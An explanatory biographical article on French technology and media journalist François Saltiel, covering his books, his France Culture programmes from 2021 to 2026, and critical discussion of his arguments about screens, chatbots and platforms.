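# François Saltiel: French journalist of technology and media, and host of "Le Meilleur des mondes"

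## Training, television work for Arte and books

François Saltiel is a French journalist, author and teacher who works on digital technology and the media. French listeners know him mainly for "Le Meilleur des mondes", the weekly debate on new technologies that he launched on the radio station France Culture in September 2021, and for the daily column and the programme on how news is made that followed it. Before moving to radio, he worked for the television channel Arte and wrote two books about how phones and social networks affect people's lives.

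France Culture is a talk station for ideas, knowledge and the arts, run by the public broadcaster Radio France. According to its brochure for the 2021 season, it had 1.58 million listeners a day, a record, and 29 million on-demand listens a month. Sandrine Treiner, its director at the time, wrote in the brochure that the station's analysis of events should rest on research and experience more than on "self-proclaimed opinions". Arte, based in Strasbourg, is the Franco-German public television channel for culture and current affairs.

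At France Culture, a "producteur" conceives a programme and presents it on air but, unlike some English "producers", has nothing to do with financing it. Emmanuel Laurentin, a journalist and historian, created the station's history programme "La Fabrique de l'Histoire" in 1999 and was its producteur for years, according to the Collège de France's profile *Emmanuel Laurentin*. A producteur can also take over an existing programme. When Patrick Cohen took over the Sunday debate "L'Esprit public" in 2021, the station announced that he now "produced" it. So when Satellifacts credited Saltiel with producing "Le Meilleur des mondes" in *France Culture* (2023), a trade news item, it meant that he presented the programme.

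### Television and teaching

The best account of Saltiel's career before radio is a two-sentence notice that France Culture published in August 2021 alongside the announcement of his new programme. It describes him as a journalist for Arte's "28 minutes", a producteur, a teacher at the Institut français de presse and an author published by Flammarion. "Producteur" could mean either the radio post he was about to take up or earlier work in television production. Neither this notice nor the introduction to a long interview in Méta-Media (2025), the journal of France Télévisions' media lab, gives his schooling, his first jobs, the year he joined "28 minutes", the segments he made for it, any documentary or series of his, or the subjects he taught.

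"28 minutes" has been on air since 2012 and, despite its name, lasts about 46 minutes. Its host is Élisabeth Quin, a journalist, novelist and film critic. *Elisabeth Quin*, a page on the streaming service Sooner, describes it as a daily culture and debate programme. From Monday to Friday, a figure from the arts takes a position on a current topic, and the discussion may approach the news through history, science, economics or politics. ARTE's German listing, *28 Minuten* (2012), says humour and polemic are welcome. One edition from September 2025 featured the actors Arielle Dombasle and Laurent Stocker on a new look at La Fontaine's fables, then turned to Donald Trump's conflict with the American central bank and the danger to the world economy.

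France Culture's approach would have been familiar to Saltiel, since the station, like that programme, has people who have studied a subject in the news discuss it. He was not the only one to move there from television. In the same season the station gave a Saturday programme to Nora Hamadi, who presented "Vox Pop" on Arte, and Cohen was a regular on the France 5 talk show "C à vous". Treiner's brochure listed Saltiel's programme among several new weekly magazines and described its subject as the uses of digital technology, which is broader than news about gadgets or companies.

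Saltiel taught at the Institut français de presse, which belongs to the department of information and communication sciences at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. The institute has a journalism school recognised by the profession and six master's degrees in media studies and communication, so it trains both reporters and media researchers. Saltiel's books combine elements of both fields, telling stories as a reporter does and drawing on sociologists and philosophers to interpret them.

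### From hashtags to "contactless" life

His first book appears to be *Le vendeur de thé qui changea le monde avec un hashtag* ("The tea seller who changed the world with a hashtag"), from 2018. Its subtitle translates as "and other stories of # that transform our lives", and it seems to be a collection of cases, each centred on a hashtag. The date comes from a footnote in *Un podcast hebdomadaire sur notre dystopie quotidienne* (vmagnin, 2023), a listener's post on the French free-software site LinuxFr, which counts two Flammarion books in all. This is a weak source for a bibliography, but it is consistent with France Culture's 2021 notice, which says Saltiel "notably" published his 2020 essay and so implies at least one other title.

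People still ask Saltiel about his second book, which was the subject of a Méta-Media interview in June 2025, nearly five years after its publication. Flammarion published the 224-page essay on 30 September 2020 with the subtitle *Selfie d'un monde en chute*, roughly "selfie of a falling world". The main title applies *sans contact*, the French term for contactless card payment, to a whole society. Judging by the titles alone, his outlook had darkened since his 2018 book, whose title suggested that a hashtag could change the world.

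In *La société du sans contact*, Saltiel (2020) observes that a person can now live an entire life behind a screen. People work remotely, algorithms filter potential partners, and users embellish their private lives for social networks. He argues that this permanent connection moves people further apart, and supports this with odd and striking stories. Uber dismissed 3,500 employees within minutes over Zoom. Twitter considered offering its staff remote work for life. Google tried to "privatise" megacities. Lonely people fell in love with talking machines, and mourners talked to an avatar of the person they had lost.

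Uber and Twitter acted in the spring of 2020, while the pandemic kept offices shut, so a dismissal by Zoom is weaker evidence of a long drift away from human contact than it would have been a year earlier. The lockdowns don't explain the speed, though, since they didn't require a company to dismiss thousands of people in a few minutes. The avatars of the dead are better evidence, because no health rule pushed anyone towards them. Saltiel's writing about them also looks far-sighted now, because he was describing people's attachment to conversational machines two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

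After the stories, Saltiel turns to the people who design the tools, the "architects of Silicon Valley", who he says share values ranging from transhumanism to libertarian philosophy. Transhumanists want technology to carry human beings past their biological limits, including, for some, death. The talking avatar of a dead relative is a modest, household version of that idea. Libertarians want as little state as possible, and Saltiel thinks their philosophy undermines democracy by weakening the sovereignty of states. Google's ambitions for cities are presumably an example, since a company that runs a city does work that voters would otherwise control. The book is ultimately a call to resist GAFAM, the French acronym for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

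This step is the most open to doubt, because it is easier to show that the founders hold certain beliefs than that those beliefs shaped the product. A company can sell video calls without any view on immortality, and a manager who dismisses staff over Zoom may simply want to get it over with. Saltiel also had a plainer explanation, which he put first in the 2025 interview.

### The argument five years on

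That explanation is commercial. Saltiel told Alexandra Klinnik of Méta-Media that the screen is now a constant intermediary in daily life, and above all a commercial one. Applications earn money from things that people used to do directly and without thinking. He linked this to the American scholar Sherry Turkle's idea that technology leaves people "alone together", expecting more and more of their devices because they expect less and less of each other. The companies advertise a better world, which in practice means a faster and more efficient one.

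Klinnik asked where one could see social networks disguising reality, as the book says they do. Saltiel answered that anything people tell about their lives online is staged, even when they mean to be sincere, because they choose a photograph, think of who will read them, and end up writing for a community. The design of the networks adds pressure, since users who want to be noticed do better by dividing people or playing on emotion. He cited the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan's point that the frame alters the message.

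People also stage themselves at dinner parties, and the word "disguise" assumes an undisguised reality. In the same issue, Lasana Harris, a professor of social neuroscience at University College London, gave a reason to doubt that such a reality ever existed, though he was not replying to Saltiel. He cited classic experiments from the 1940s to the 1960s in which people agreed with what everyone around them claimed to see, against their own perception. In his view, reality has always been partly an agreement among neighbours. Harris also criticised the platforms, arguing that their algorithms select whatever will provoke an emotional reaction, that repetition makes a thing familiar, and that the brain comes to take the familiar for the real. Two people with different feeds can therefore end up living in different realities. This claim is narrower than Saltiel's and easier to test, and the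 objection about dinner parties doesn't apply to it.

Saltiel is most persuasive on a smaller subject, the voice message. He observed that younger people phone each other less and less, and that a ringing phone now means parents, spam or an emergency, so they record messages instead. The speaker can talk for several minutes without interruption, and the listener can play the recording later and think before replying. Saltiel objects to this control because he sees conversation as a risk, in which the other person may react in a way nobody foresaw. He connected the habit to what he called a digital ideology, in which people plan everything and treat the unexpected as a bug.

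The example also complicates his case against Silicon Valley. Teenagers choose to send recordings even though the same phone makes calls, so the preference for control comes from the users, and the companies serve it. Similarly, in the idea Saltiel borrows from Turkle, people become disappointed in each other before they rely on machines. Yet elsewhere in the interview he holds Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook partly responsible for the decay of genuine relationships. The two accounts are compatible if each process reinforces the other, which is probably what he believes, but they lead to different policies. Better rules for platforms should bring people back together if the platforms are the cause, but would leave much of the loneliness unchanged if people were already withdrawing.

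Saltiel is less critical of video calls. He granted that FaceTime, Apple's video-call service, makes up for some of the distance between people, but he borrowed the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's observation that the face-to-face is simulated, because callers who believe they are looking into each other's eyes are looking at a camera lens. He sees the same simulation, taken much further, in chatbots. A chatbot, which may have a first name, addresses the user with the familiar *tu* and gives advice, so the user feels that an exchange is taking place. Saltiel denied that there is any exchange and said the user is talking to a vacuum cleaner that seems intelligent but is just as stupid as any other.

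The vacuum cleaner comparison is wrong about what these systems can do, since they can draft contracts and repair programs. It works better as a remark about company, but if conversation means risking an unforeseen answer, as Saltiel defines it, a chatbot offers some of that too. Laurence Dierickx, who teaches at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, explained in the same issue of Méta-Media that a slight change in the wording of a request can produce a very different reply. A chatbot conversation probably lacks a second person with something at stake, who might be hurt by what one says or get up and leave. Saltiel's complaint about voice messages fits this reading well, because people who record a message don't see the listener's reaction.

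Zuckerberg came up because he wants chatbots to become people's new friends, a plan Saltiel had already discussed on the radio. Saltiel described it as a business pattern typical of new technology, in which a company helps create a problem, here loneliness, then offers the remedy and profits both times. The criticism depends on how much of the loneliness social networks caused, and Saltiel was careful to say they caused it "in part".

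Klinnik then asked how to fight back. Saltiel answered that people should first identify their own vulnerabilities, but immediately admitted that someone who knows the mechanisms can still fall victim to them, because the designers use cognitive psychology to capture attention. This is an honest answer, but an awkward one for an author and teacher whose work is explaining mechanisms. If knowledge protects people only a little, part of the remedy has to lie in how companies build the tools, and the resistance to GAFAM that the book called for in 2020 can have only a limited effect.

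## "Le Meilleur des mondes": the weekly technology programme, 2021 to 2025

A year after *La société du sans contact* came out, Saltiel began hosting "Le Meilleur des mondes" on France Culture, where he discussed the same technologies with other people. The programme aired on Fridays from 9 to 10 p.m. Pod Engine's directory page for the programme dates the first podcast episode to Thursday 2 September 2021, so the first broadcast was probably the following evening.

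In its launch brochure, France Culture promised a programme that would "put the future up for debate" and question the new technologies reshaping society. Three guests would join Saltiel each week to explore the thin line between fiction and reality, and between utopia and dystopia.

Debating the future only makes sense if people have some say in it. A programme built on debate therefore rests on the assumption that a society might reject a technology. Technology companies, by contrast, tend to present their products as the next step, which leaves the public to decide only how fast to adopt them.

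The station ran a different magazine each weekday at 9 p.m., with education on Monday, the environment on Tuesday, justice on Wednesday, geography on Thursday and Saltiel's programme on Friday. This schedule suggests that the station saw technology as a public question, like education and justice, while science had its own daily hour in the afternoon, "La Méthode scientifique". The station also covered the digital and creative industries in Frédéric Martel's "Soft Power", on Sunday evenings, and for that November it planned an eight-part podcast by Julien Le Bot on the political history of the internet.

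In the same brochure, Treiner wrote that climate change and the pandemic were making people revisit the foundations of their ideas of progress. That mood also made a weekly debate about whether new technology makes life better an obvious programme to commission.

### A title with two meanings

*Le Meilleur des mondes* is the French title of *Brave New World*, the 1932 novel by the English writer Aldous Huxley. In Huxley's World State, technicians grow babies in bottles, sort them into castes before birth and train them in their sleep to like the lives they will lead. Adults who feel unhappy take a drug called soma. The government rarely needs force because it has already given almost everyone what they want.

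The French title means "the best of worlds", a phrase that was already ironic before Huxley. The philosopher Leibniz argued that God had created the best of all possible worlds, and Voltaire mocked the idea in *Candide* (1759), where Doctor Pangloss keeps repeating it through war, shipwreck and an earthquake. A French listener who has never read Huxley may take the title simply as a promise. The station's description uses both meanings, going from "the promise of a better world" to Huxley's book in a single sentence.

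Huxley suits Saltiel better than George Orwell would have, because the dystopia of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depends on fear, while Saltiel complained in his book about things people adopt willingly for their speed and convenience. Huxley is only a partial fit, though, since his citizens are hardly ever alone and their society treats a taste for solitude as a defect. The isolated people behind screens whom Saltiel described are closer to those in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), who live in separate underground rooms and talk through a machine.

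### The hour on air and the evening on Twitch

With three guests and a presenter sharing the hour, each guest had perhaps fifteen minutes, enough to state a position and answer an objection but not to go through much evidence. Radio debates often have this limit, but it is harder to work within when the subject is technology, because guests may have to explain how something works before they can disagree about it.

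On 16 January 2023, Satellifacts reported that Saltiel would be live on France Culture's Twitch channel every Friday from 8:30 to 11 p.m. Twitch is a video platform best known for video game broadcasts, and viewers can comment in a live chat. Saltiel would host the stream for half an hour before the radio programme and an hour after it, and his guests would talk with viewers about "the issues of the future".

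The station had opened the channel the previous October, during "Et maintenant ?", a festival of ideas it had founded with Arte in 2021 and aimed particularly at people aged 18 to 30. Saltiel, who came from Arte and presented a programme about digital life, was an obvious person to try it. The format also suited his view of conversation as a risk, because strangers could ask guests questions they hadn't prepared for.

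Using Twitch was awkward because it belongs to Amazon, one of the five companies that Saltiel's book had called on readers to resist. A public broadcaster that wants to reach people who don't listen to the radio has to go where they already are, and France Culture had long done so. In 2021 it had 2.2 million fans on Facebook and 777,000 followers on Twitter. Still, a programme that questions the power of platforms gives up a little of its independence when it needs one of them to talk to its audience. The best defence is probably that the hour on air didn't depend on Twitch, so if Amazon had closed the channel, the programme would have lost its chat but stayed on the radio.

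Access to the recordings raised a similar but smaller problem. In the LinuxFr post that recommended the programme, four days before the Twitch announcement, vmagnin explained that listeners could stream every edition since the first on the station's site, but could download only those from the previous two months. He gave the address of the RSS feed, an open format that lets people follow a podcast in any application, and linked to an earlier forum discussion about access to Radio France's podcasts. The download limit matters to readers committed to free software because someone who can only stream an old edition depends on the broadcaster to keep it online.

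His post also offers a little evidence of how the programme came across. He called it a weekly podcast "on our daily dystopia", although the description he quoted gave equal weight to utopia. This is only one listener's headline, but the programme's title, a reference to Huxley, invites that reading and puts guests who think a technology will do some good on the defensive from the start.

### Dystopias in Nantes

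Eight weeks after the launch, Saltiel took the programme to the Utopiales, the international science fiction festival in Nantes, where writers, illustrators and film-makers meet scientists and researchers. The Cité des congrès, the conference centre that has hosted the festival since 2000, particularly welcomed its return because the 2020 edition had been suddenly cancelled on the eve of its opening. The centre recalled the cancellation in the festival programme, Utopiales (2021), and described the festival as a laboratory for thinking about society and technology.

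France Culture (2021) announced that five programmes would be held on a stage at the festival on Friday 29 October. Saltiel's was scheduled first, before an audience from noon to 1 p.m., for broadcast at 9 that evening. It was titled "Que reste-t-il de nos dystopies ?" ("What is left of our dystopias?"), a play on Charles Trenet's wartime song about what remains of old loves.

The question has two possible readings. Perhaps so much of the old fiction has come true that it no longer works as a warning. By that autumn, people in France were showing a code on their phones to get into a café, a scene a novelist might have invented ten years earlier to make readers uneasy. Or perhaps the stories have become so common that they now comfort audiences, who enjoy seeing the world end without drawing any conclusion from it.

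The guests were Yannick Rumpala, a political scientist at Université Côte d'Azur who wrote a book in 2018 on what science fiction can contribute to thinking about the ecological future; Sylvie Denis, who writes novels, stories and essays and translates science fiction and fantasy; and Xavier Dollo, a bookseller, author and publisher. Between them, they were well placed to discuss how dystopias affect people's sense of what is possible, why a ruined world is easier to write about than a contented one, and which of the two readers buy.

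All three guests, however, take science fiction seriously, either professionally or as a subject of research, and none came from a technology company, a regulator or an engineering laboratory. They may have disagreed about particular books, but a guest who thought dystopias had simply made the public afraid of useful inventions would have brought more disagreement. The festival explains the choice of guests. Right after Saltiel's recording, Tewfik Hakem's "Affinités culturelles" was due to discuss the influence of dystopia on young authors with two comic-book artists and a publisher, so the station gave more than two hours of its day to the genre.

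### Pierre Cassou-Noguès and machines that mean well

On 17 June 2022, towards the end of the first season, Saltiel interviewed the philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès, who noted the date on his website under the heading *Philosophy and contemporary technology* (2022). Cassou-Noguès teaches at Université Paris 8 and uses invented stories to do philosophy. He defended this method in *Mon zombie et moi* (2010), arguing that a story can show what is conceivable before anyone has built it. His approach suited a programme that had promised to move between fiction and reality.

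Cassou-Noguès is most closely associated with what he calls the "bene-veillance" of machines. The word combines *bienveillance*, French for kindness, with *surveillance*, and suggests a machine that monitors its users to look after them, such as a watch that tracks its owner's heartbeat and warns of trouble. He was still developing the theme the following winter, when he discussed it on the Swiss broadcaster RTS along with fake news and ChatGPT, as he noted in *ChatGPT and the Bene-veillance of Machines* (2023).

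This worry differs from the usual one about surveillance, that a state or company will use the information it gathers against people. If the machine really does help, its user has no reason to withhold information from it and some reason to share more. The reference to Huxley fits because the World State in *Brave New World* also keeps its citizens comfortable. But some monitoring is plainly good. An old woman who falls in her kitchen is better off if a sensor detects the fall. The important questions seem to be whether she can switch the sensor off and who else learns that she fell.

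That argument is Cassou-Noguès's. His note contains only the date and the name of the programme, so it doesn't show what Saltiel put to him or whether the two men disagreed. Their interests do overlap, since Saltiel had written about people who grow attached to talking machines, and a device that seems to care about its user could prompt such an attachment.

### Off the printed schedule

The programme kept its Friday hour for three seasons. In the third, France Culture (2023) added a repeat on Saturdays from 10 to 11 p.m. The station's new director, Emelie de Jong, who had run programming at Arte's headquarters, also gave Saltiel a daily column in the morning programme, "Un monde connecté". The station's brochure described him as the producteur of "Le Meilleur des mondes".

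A year later, the weekly programme no longer appeared in the printed schedule. France Culture (2024) had moved its evening magazines an hour earlier, to 8 p.m., and presented them as a group meant to help people "make society". The magazines on education, the environment and justice kept their evenings. Thursday was given to sociology, and Friday to "Douce France", a new programme by Nora Hamadi about the country's diversity. At 9 p.m., Saltiel's old hour, the station now broadcast serial fiction, followed by poetry and readings. The schedule no longer included the Saturday repeat, and it listed Saltiel only for his morning column.

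The programme lost its place on the printed schedule in 2024, a year before Saltiel had another weekly magazine on that schedule. It may have continued online as a podcast in between, but the brochure has no mention of it.

The station gave no reason for the change. It published overall audience figures, which had grown to nearly 2 million listeners a day by 2023–24, but none for "Le Meilleur des mondes", so a small audience is only one possible explanation. The geography magazine lost its evening slot at the same time, which suggests a wider rearrangement, and with Saltiel on air every weekday morning the station may have considered technology covered. But a column of a few minutes has room for only one voice and could not reproduce the programme's discussions among three guests who could contradict each other.

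"Le Meilleur des mondes" was missing again from the 2025–26 schedule that France Culture (2025) published the following summer. Saltiel again had a weekly hour, on Fridays at 2 p.m., but it had a new title and covered how news is made.

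## "Un monde connecté" and "La Fabrique de l'information": the daily column and the turn to media

Saltiel's column kept its slot while the station moved its weekly magazines around. "Un monde connecté" ("A connected world") airs at 8:52 a.m. in "Les Matins", the morning programme that Guillaume Erner presents from 6:30 to 9. Pod Engine's *Un monde connecté*, a directory page, lists 24 August 2023 as the start of the podcast feed. That was a Thursday, so the column probably began the following week.

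"Les Matins" had just gained half an hour, and France Culture used part of it for new short slots. In the first season, Aurélie Jean, a scientist and company founder, talked about algorithms in one of these slots each week, while Saltiel covered technology news. A year later Jean's slot had gone, and Saltiel was the only columnist in the morning listings whose subject was digital technology.

### Three minutes before nine

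According to the station, Saltiel dissects ("décortique") one piece of digital news every day. His column airs between the 8:45 bulletin and Lucile Commeaux's culture column at 8:55. Four columns listed on Rephonic's directory page for *Un monde connecté* last between 3 minutes 18 seconds and 3 minutes 30 seconds. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is between 500 and 600 words, enough for a fact, some background and an opinion.

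The column originally ran from Monday to Friday. In 2025–26 France Culture cut it to Monday to Thursday and gave Fridays to Gilles Gressani, director of the review *Le Grand Continent*, who discusses a speech from that week's international news. Saltiel also had a new hour-long weekly programme on Friday afternoons, so his total airtime rose from about 17 minutes a week to an hour and a quarter.

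Rephonic lists the podcast as sixth on Apple's French chart for technology news podcasts, though it has only 28 ratings. Most listeners presumably hear the column on the radio.

### Four columns from the end of 2025

The four columns on Rephonic's list seem to date from around December 2025, since one is about a contract renewed that month and another is about a Christmas advert. The list gives the opening lines of each notice, which are better evidence of what interests Saltiel than of what he concludes.

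The most political of the four concerns Palantir, an American company that sells software for finding connections in large datasets. The DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, had just renewed its contract with Palantir for three years. Saltiel's notice reports the renewal in one sentence and turns in the next to who founded the company. His 2020 book follows the same order, moving from the product to the beliefs of the people behind it and then to the sovereignty of states.

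That step was doubtful for video calls, but it is much easier to defend for Palantir. The left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul made the argument in a written question to the interior minister, *Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir*. He noted that one founder, evidently Peter Thiel, is known for believing that defending freedom requires breaking out of the democratic framework. He also quoted the researcher Arnaud Miranda, who reads a recent Palantir manifesto as a plan to turn the state into a subsidiary of the company's digital infrastructure. Saintoul was not speaking for Saltiel, but a journalist has good reason to ask about the founders of a company that publishes its political aims and sells software to a spy agency.

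There is also a practical case against the contract. Analysts who work in one company's software every day can't easily leave it, and if the company is foreign, another government may have some hold over it. The reason the French government eventually gave was closer to this one. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI would switch to ArgonOS, made by the French company ChapsVision, as part of a wider push for sovereign technology. The Next Web's *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* (2026) noted the odd timing, only six months after the renewal. The government had reopened a question soon after Saltiel raised it, although moving an intelligence agency's data to new software is much harder than announcing the switch.

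Another column addresses artificial intelligence through a viral animated Christmas advert about an unloved wolf, released by the French supermarket chain Intermarché. Saltiel's notice attributes the advert's success to its story and adds that the film did not rely on AI. A few years earlier, the absence of AI would not have been worth mentioning. But by the time of the column, Coca-Cola had released AI-generated Christmas adverts two years running, drawing a good deal of mockery, and human work had become a distinguishing feature.

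The notice credits the wolf's popularity to the story, which is a reason not to take it as a sign that the public rejects AI. A viewer moved by a lonely wolf has probably not wondered how the studio drew it. "Made without AI" is also a selling point. Saltiel had complained that technology companies profit from the loneliness they help to cause, and a supermarket can profit from people's unease about technology in much the same way.

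The third column is about Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo was gaining ground in San Francisco, and its cars had started to drive more assertively, apparently to win people over. The subject suits a three-minute column because anyone who has sat behind a timid driver understands the problem. A car that always gives way is safe but frustrating, and in heavy traffic it may hardly move. But teaching it to push in a little makes it drive more like the humans it was supposed to improve on.

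In Waymo's own safety analyses, its cars have so far had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the company recalled its software in 2024 and 2025 after cars hit a pole, gates and chains. An assertive car may be safe at junctions and still fail to detect obstacles like these.

The remaining column covers a special issue of the magazine *Society*, produced with Forbidden Stories, an organisation that continues the work of journalists who have been silenced or killed. The issue presents ten such investigations. Forbidden Stories has a link to technology, Saltiel's usual subject, because it coordinated the 2021 investigation into Pegasus, a spyware program that infects phones. But the column is mainly about how news gets made and who tries to stop it, which by then was the subject of his weekly programme.

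The column's feed also includes material that isn't Saltiel's. In April 2026 it carried "Sam Altman, le messie de l'IA", a four-part series about the head of OpenAI in which Erner interviewed the sociologist Olivier Alexandre and the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux. Three of the four parts alone last 45 minutes. "Les Matins" used its main interview, rather than the column, to cover AI at length.

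### From technology to the making of news

"La Fabrique de l'information" means roughly "the making of the news". A *fabrique* is a workshop, and France Culture had already used the word for its history programme. The station promised an hour on how news is produced behind the scenes, from newsrooms to content creators, and on how disinformation works. The title covers both subjects, because the verb *fabriquer* can also mean to make something up. Emelie de Jong, the station's director, called the programme a magazine that decodes media narratives, the stories that outlets and creators build around events and that shape how the public understands them.

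Saltiel's earlier programme, on the uses of digital technology, looked at what people do with a tool and where it might lead. "La Fabrique" looks at who put together a story that is already circulating, for whom, and what they left out. It discusses technology if that played a part. A war or a newspaper's choice of front page would suit the new programme well, but driverless cars would be an odd subject unless the question was how reporters cover them.

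The mention of content creators matters because a YouTuber who explains a war to half a million people is doing part of a newsroom's job without an editor or a foreign desk. Saltiel's column had probably covered such people already. Pod Engine lists the influencers Nasdas, AD Laurent and Alex Hitchens among the column's "guests". A French parliamentary inquiry into TikTok questioned all three in June 2025. A three-minute column has no room for guests, so Saltiel more likely talked about them or played a clip.

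Examining newsrooms and disinformation in the same hour is risky, because listeners who learn every week that journalists select, frame and dramatise may decide that all news is made up, which is what people who spread false stories would like them to think. The programme can avoid this only by explaining exactly how selective reporting differs from fabrication. If a reporter builds a narrative from three facts out of ten, another reporter can check those three and look for the other seven, but nobody can find a source for an invented quotation.

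Many of the subjects of Saltiel's first season had appeared in the June 2025 issue of Méta-Media, before the programme started. The issue's theme was "post-reality", and it included an interview in which Saltiel remarked that people can be connected without being in conversation. It also carried articles on AI in newsrooms and on Matryoshka, a pro-Russian disinformation campaign, and an interview with the photographer Niels Ackermann, who argued that the media would have to become "merchants of truth".

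The new slot was on Fridays from 2 to 3 p.m., the last in a week of magazine programmes about society. Monday's programme covered economics, Tuesday's the environment and Wednesday's education, while Thursday's was Sylvain Bourmeau's "La Suite dans les idées". Fewer people can listen at that hour than in the evening, but this probably mattered less than it once did, since de Jong described the station as the second most podcasted in France.

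The morning column was still about technology, and Saltiel also covered the subject online in "Le Fil Culture G", short for *culture générale*, or general knowledge. This is a daily series of short audio and video pieces that France Culture designed for digital platforms. Each contributor explains one field. Saltiel covers digital technology, the chef Mory Sacko covers gastronomy, Arnaud Orain covers economics, and Evelyne Heyer covers science in partnership with the national natural history museum. In this series, the station presented Saltiel as an expert who passes on knowledge, a role closer to his teaching than to chairing a debate.

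### Who decides what people listen to

The programme interprets the idea of a media narrative broadly. The title of its 30 October 2026 edition is a question about who still sets musical trends, "from Les Inrocks to Spotify". *Les Inrockuptibles*, or *Les Inrocks*, is a French magazine that became known for its long interviews with musicians. Pod Engine lists Christophe Conte and Sophian Fanen among the programme's recent guests, and they very probably appeared in this edition. Conte wrote for *Les Inrocks* for years, and Fanen wrote a book on streaming.

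In one passage, a journalist recalls interviewing Paul McCartney about the 1971 album *Ram*. The journalist thought it was a great record that too few people had heard, and that somebody had to make it known. To get the interview, the journalist had to go through the record company and McCartney's management. By this account, McCartney was delighted to talk about an undervalued album with someone who shared his musical culture.

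The anecdote shows how a critic used to influence taste. The journalist had to form a judgement and persuade the label to grant an interview about an old record, then readers had to trust the magazine enough to listen, and any of these people could have refused. Spotify's recommendations depend much more on what people with similar habits have already played, although its employees also compile playlists. A critic can argue for a record that almost nobody plays, which is hard for software that learns from plays.

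*Ram* is an awkward example for anyone nostalgic about critics, because reviewers savaged it when it came out. A later journalist who championed it was partly correcting the profession's own mistake. The old system was also under commercial pressure, since a writer who needs a star's management to agree to an interview has a reason to be kind. Both filters are flawed, but the magazine's advantage is that its readers knew who had made the choice and could write in to complain.

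The edition a week earlier, on 23 October, was closer to the programme's original brief. It called Brazil's elections a "laboratory" of digital disinformation, two days before the date set for the second round. The word also suits Brazil's remedies. In 2024 the country's electoral court banned deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) from campaigns, and its supreme court blocked the social network X for more than a month. Other countries will also have to decide whether such measures protect voters or give judges too much power over speech. The edition of 16 October was about "Naza", a documentary that, in the words of the title, "disturbs Israel". The media narrative it covered was a single film and the reaction to it.

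### One programme, two names

All three October editions came out on a Friday, the day of Saltiel's slot, and Pod Engine lists him as the host. He was therefore still making a weekly programme about the media in the autumn of 2026. Its name is less certain, because the podcast feed for these editions is titled "Le Meilleur des mondes".

The simplest explanation is that the station kept the old feed, since starting a new one would have meant asking subscribers to sign up again. Radio France also doesn't always update its feed descriptions. For example, the morning column's feed, in the listing that included the April 2026 interviews, still listed Saltiel as the producteur of "Le Meilleur des mondes", although that season's printed schedule had "La Fabrique de l'information".

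But somebody did rewrite the weekly feed's description, which now describes the subject as "the major media narratives" and how opinion takes shape, and doesn't mention technology or the future. Whoever did this could also have changed the title, so the station may have brought the old name back on air for the new subject. Huxley's title would fit reasonably well, since the World State in his novel also shapes opinion. The 2025–26 schedule confirms the name for that season only, and either explanation could account for the feed in October 2026. The same schedule confirms the column only up to the summer of 2026.
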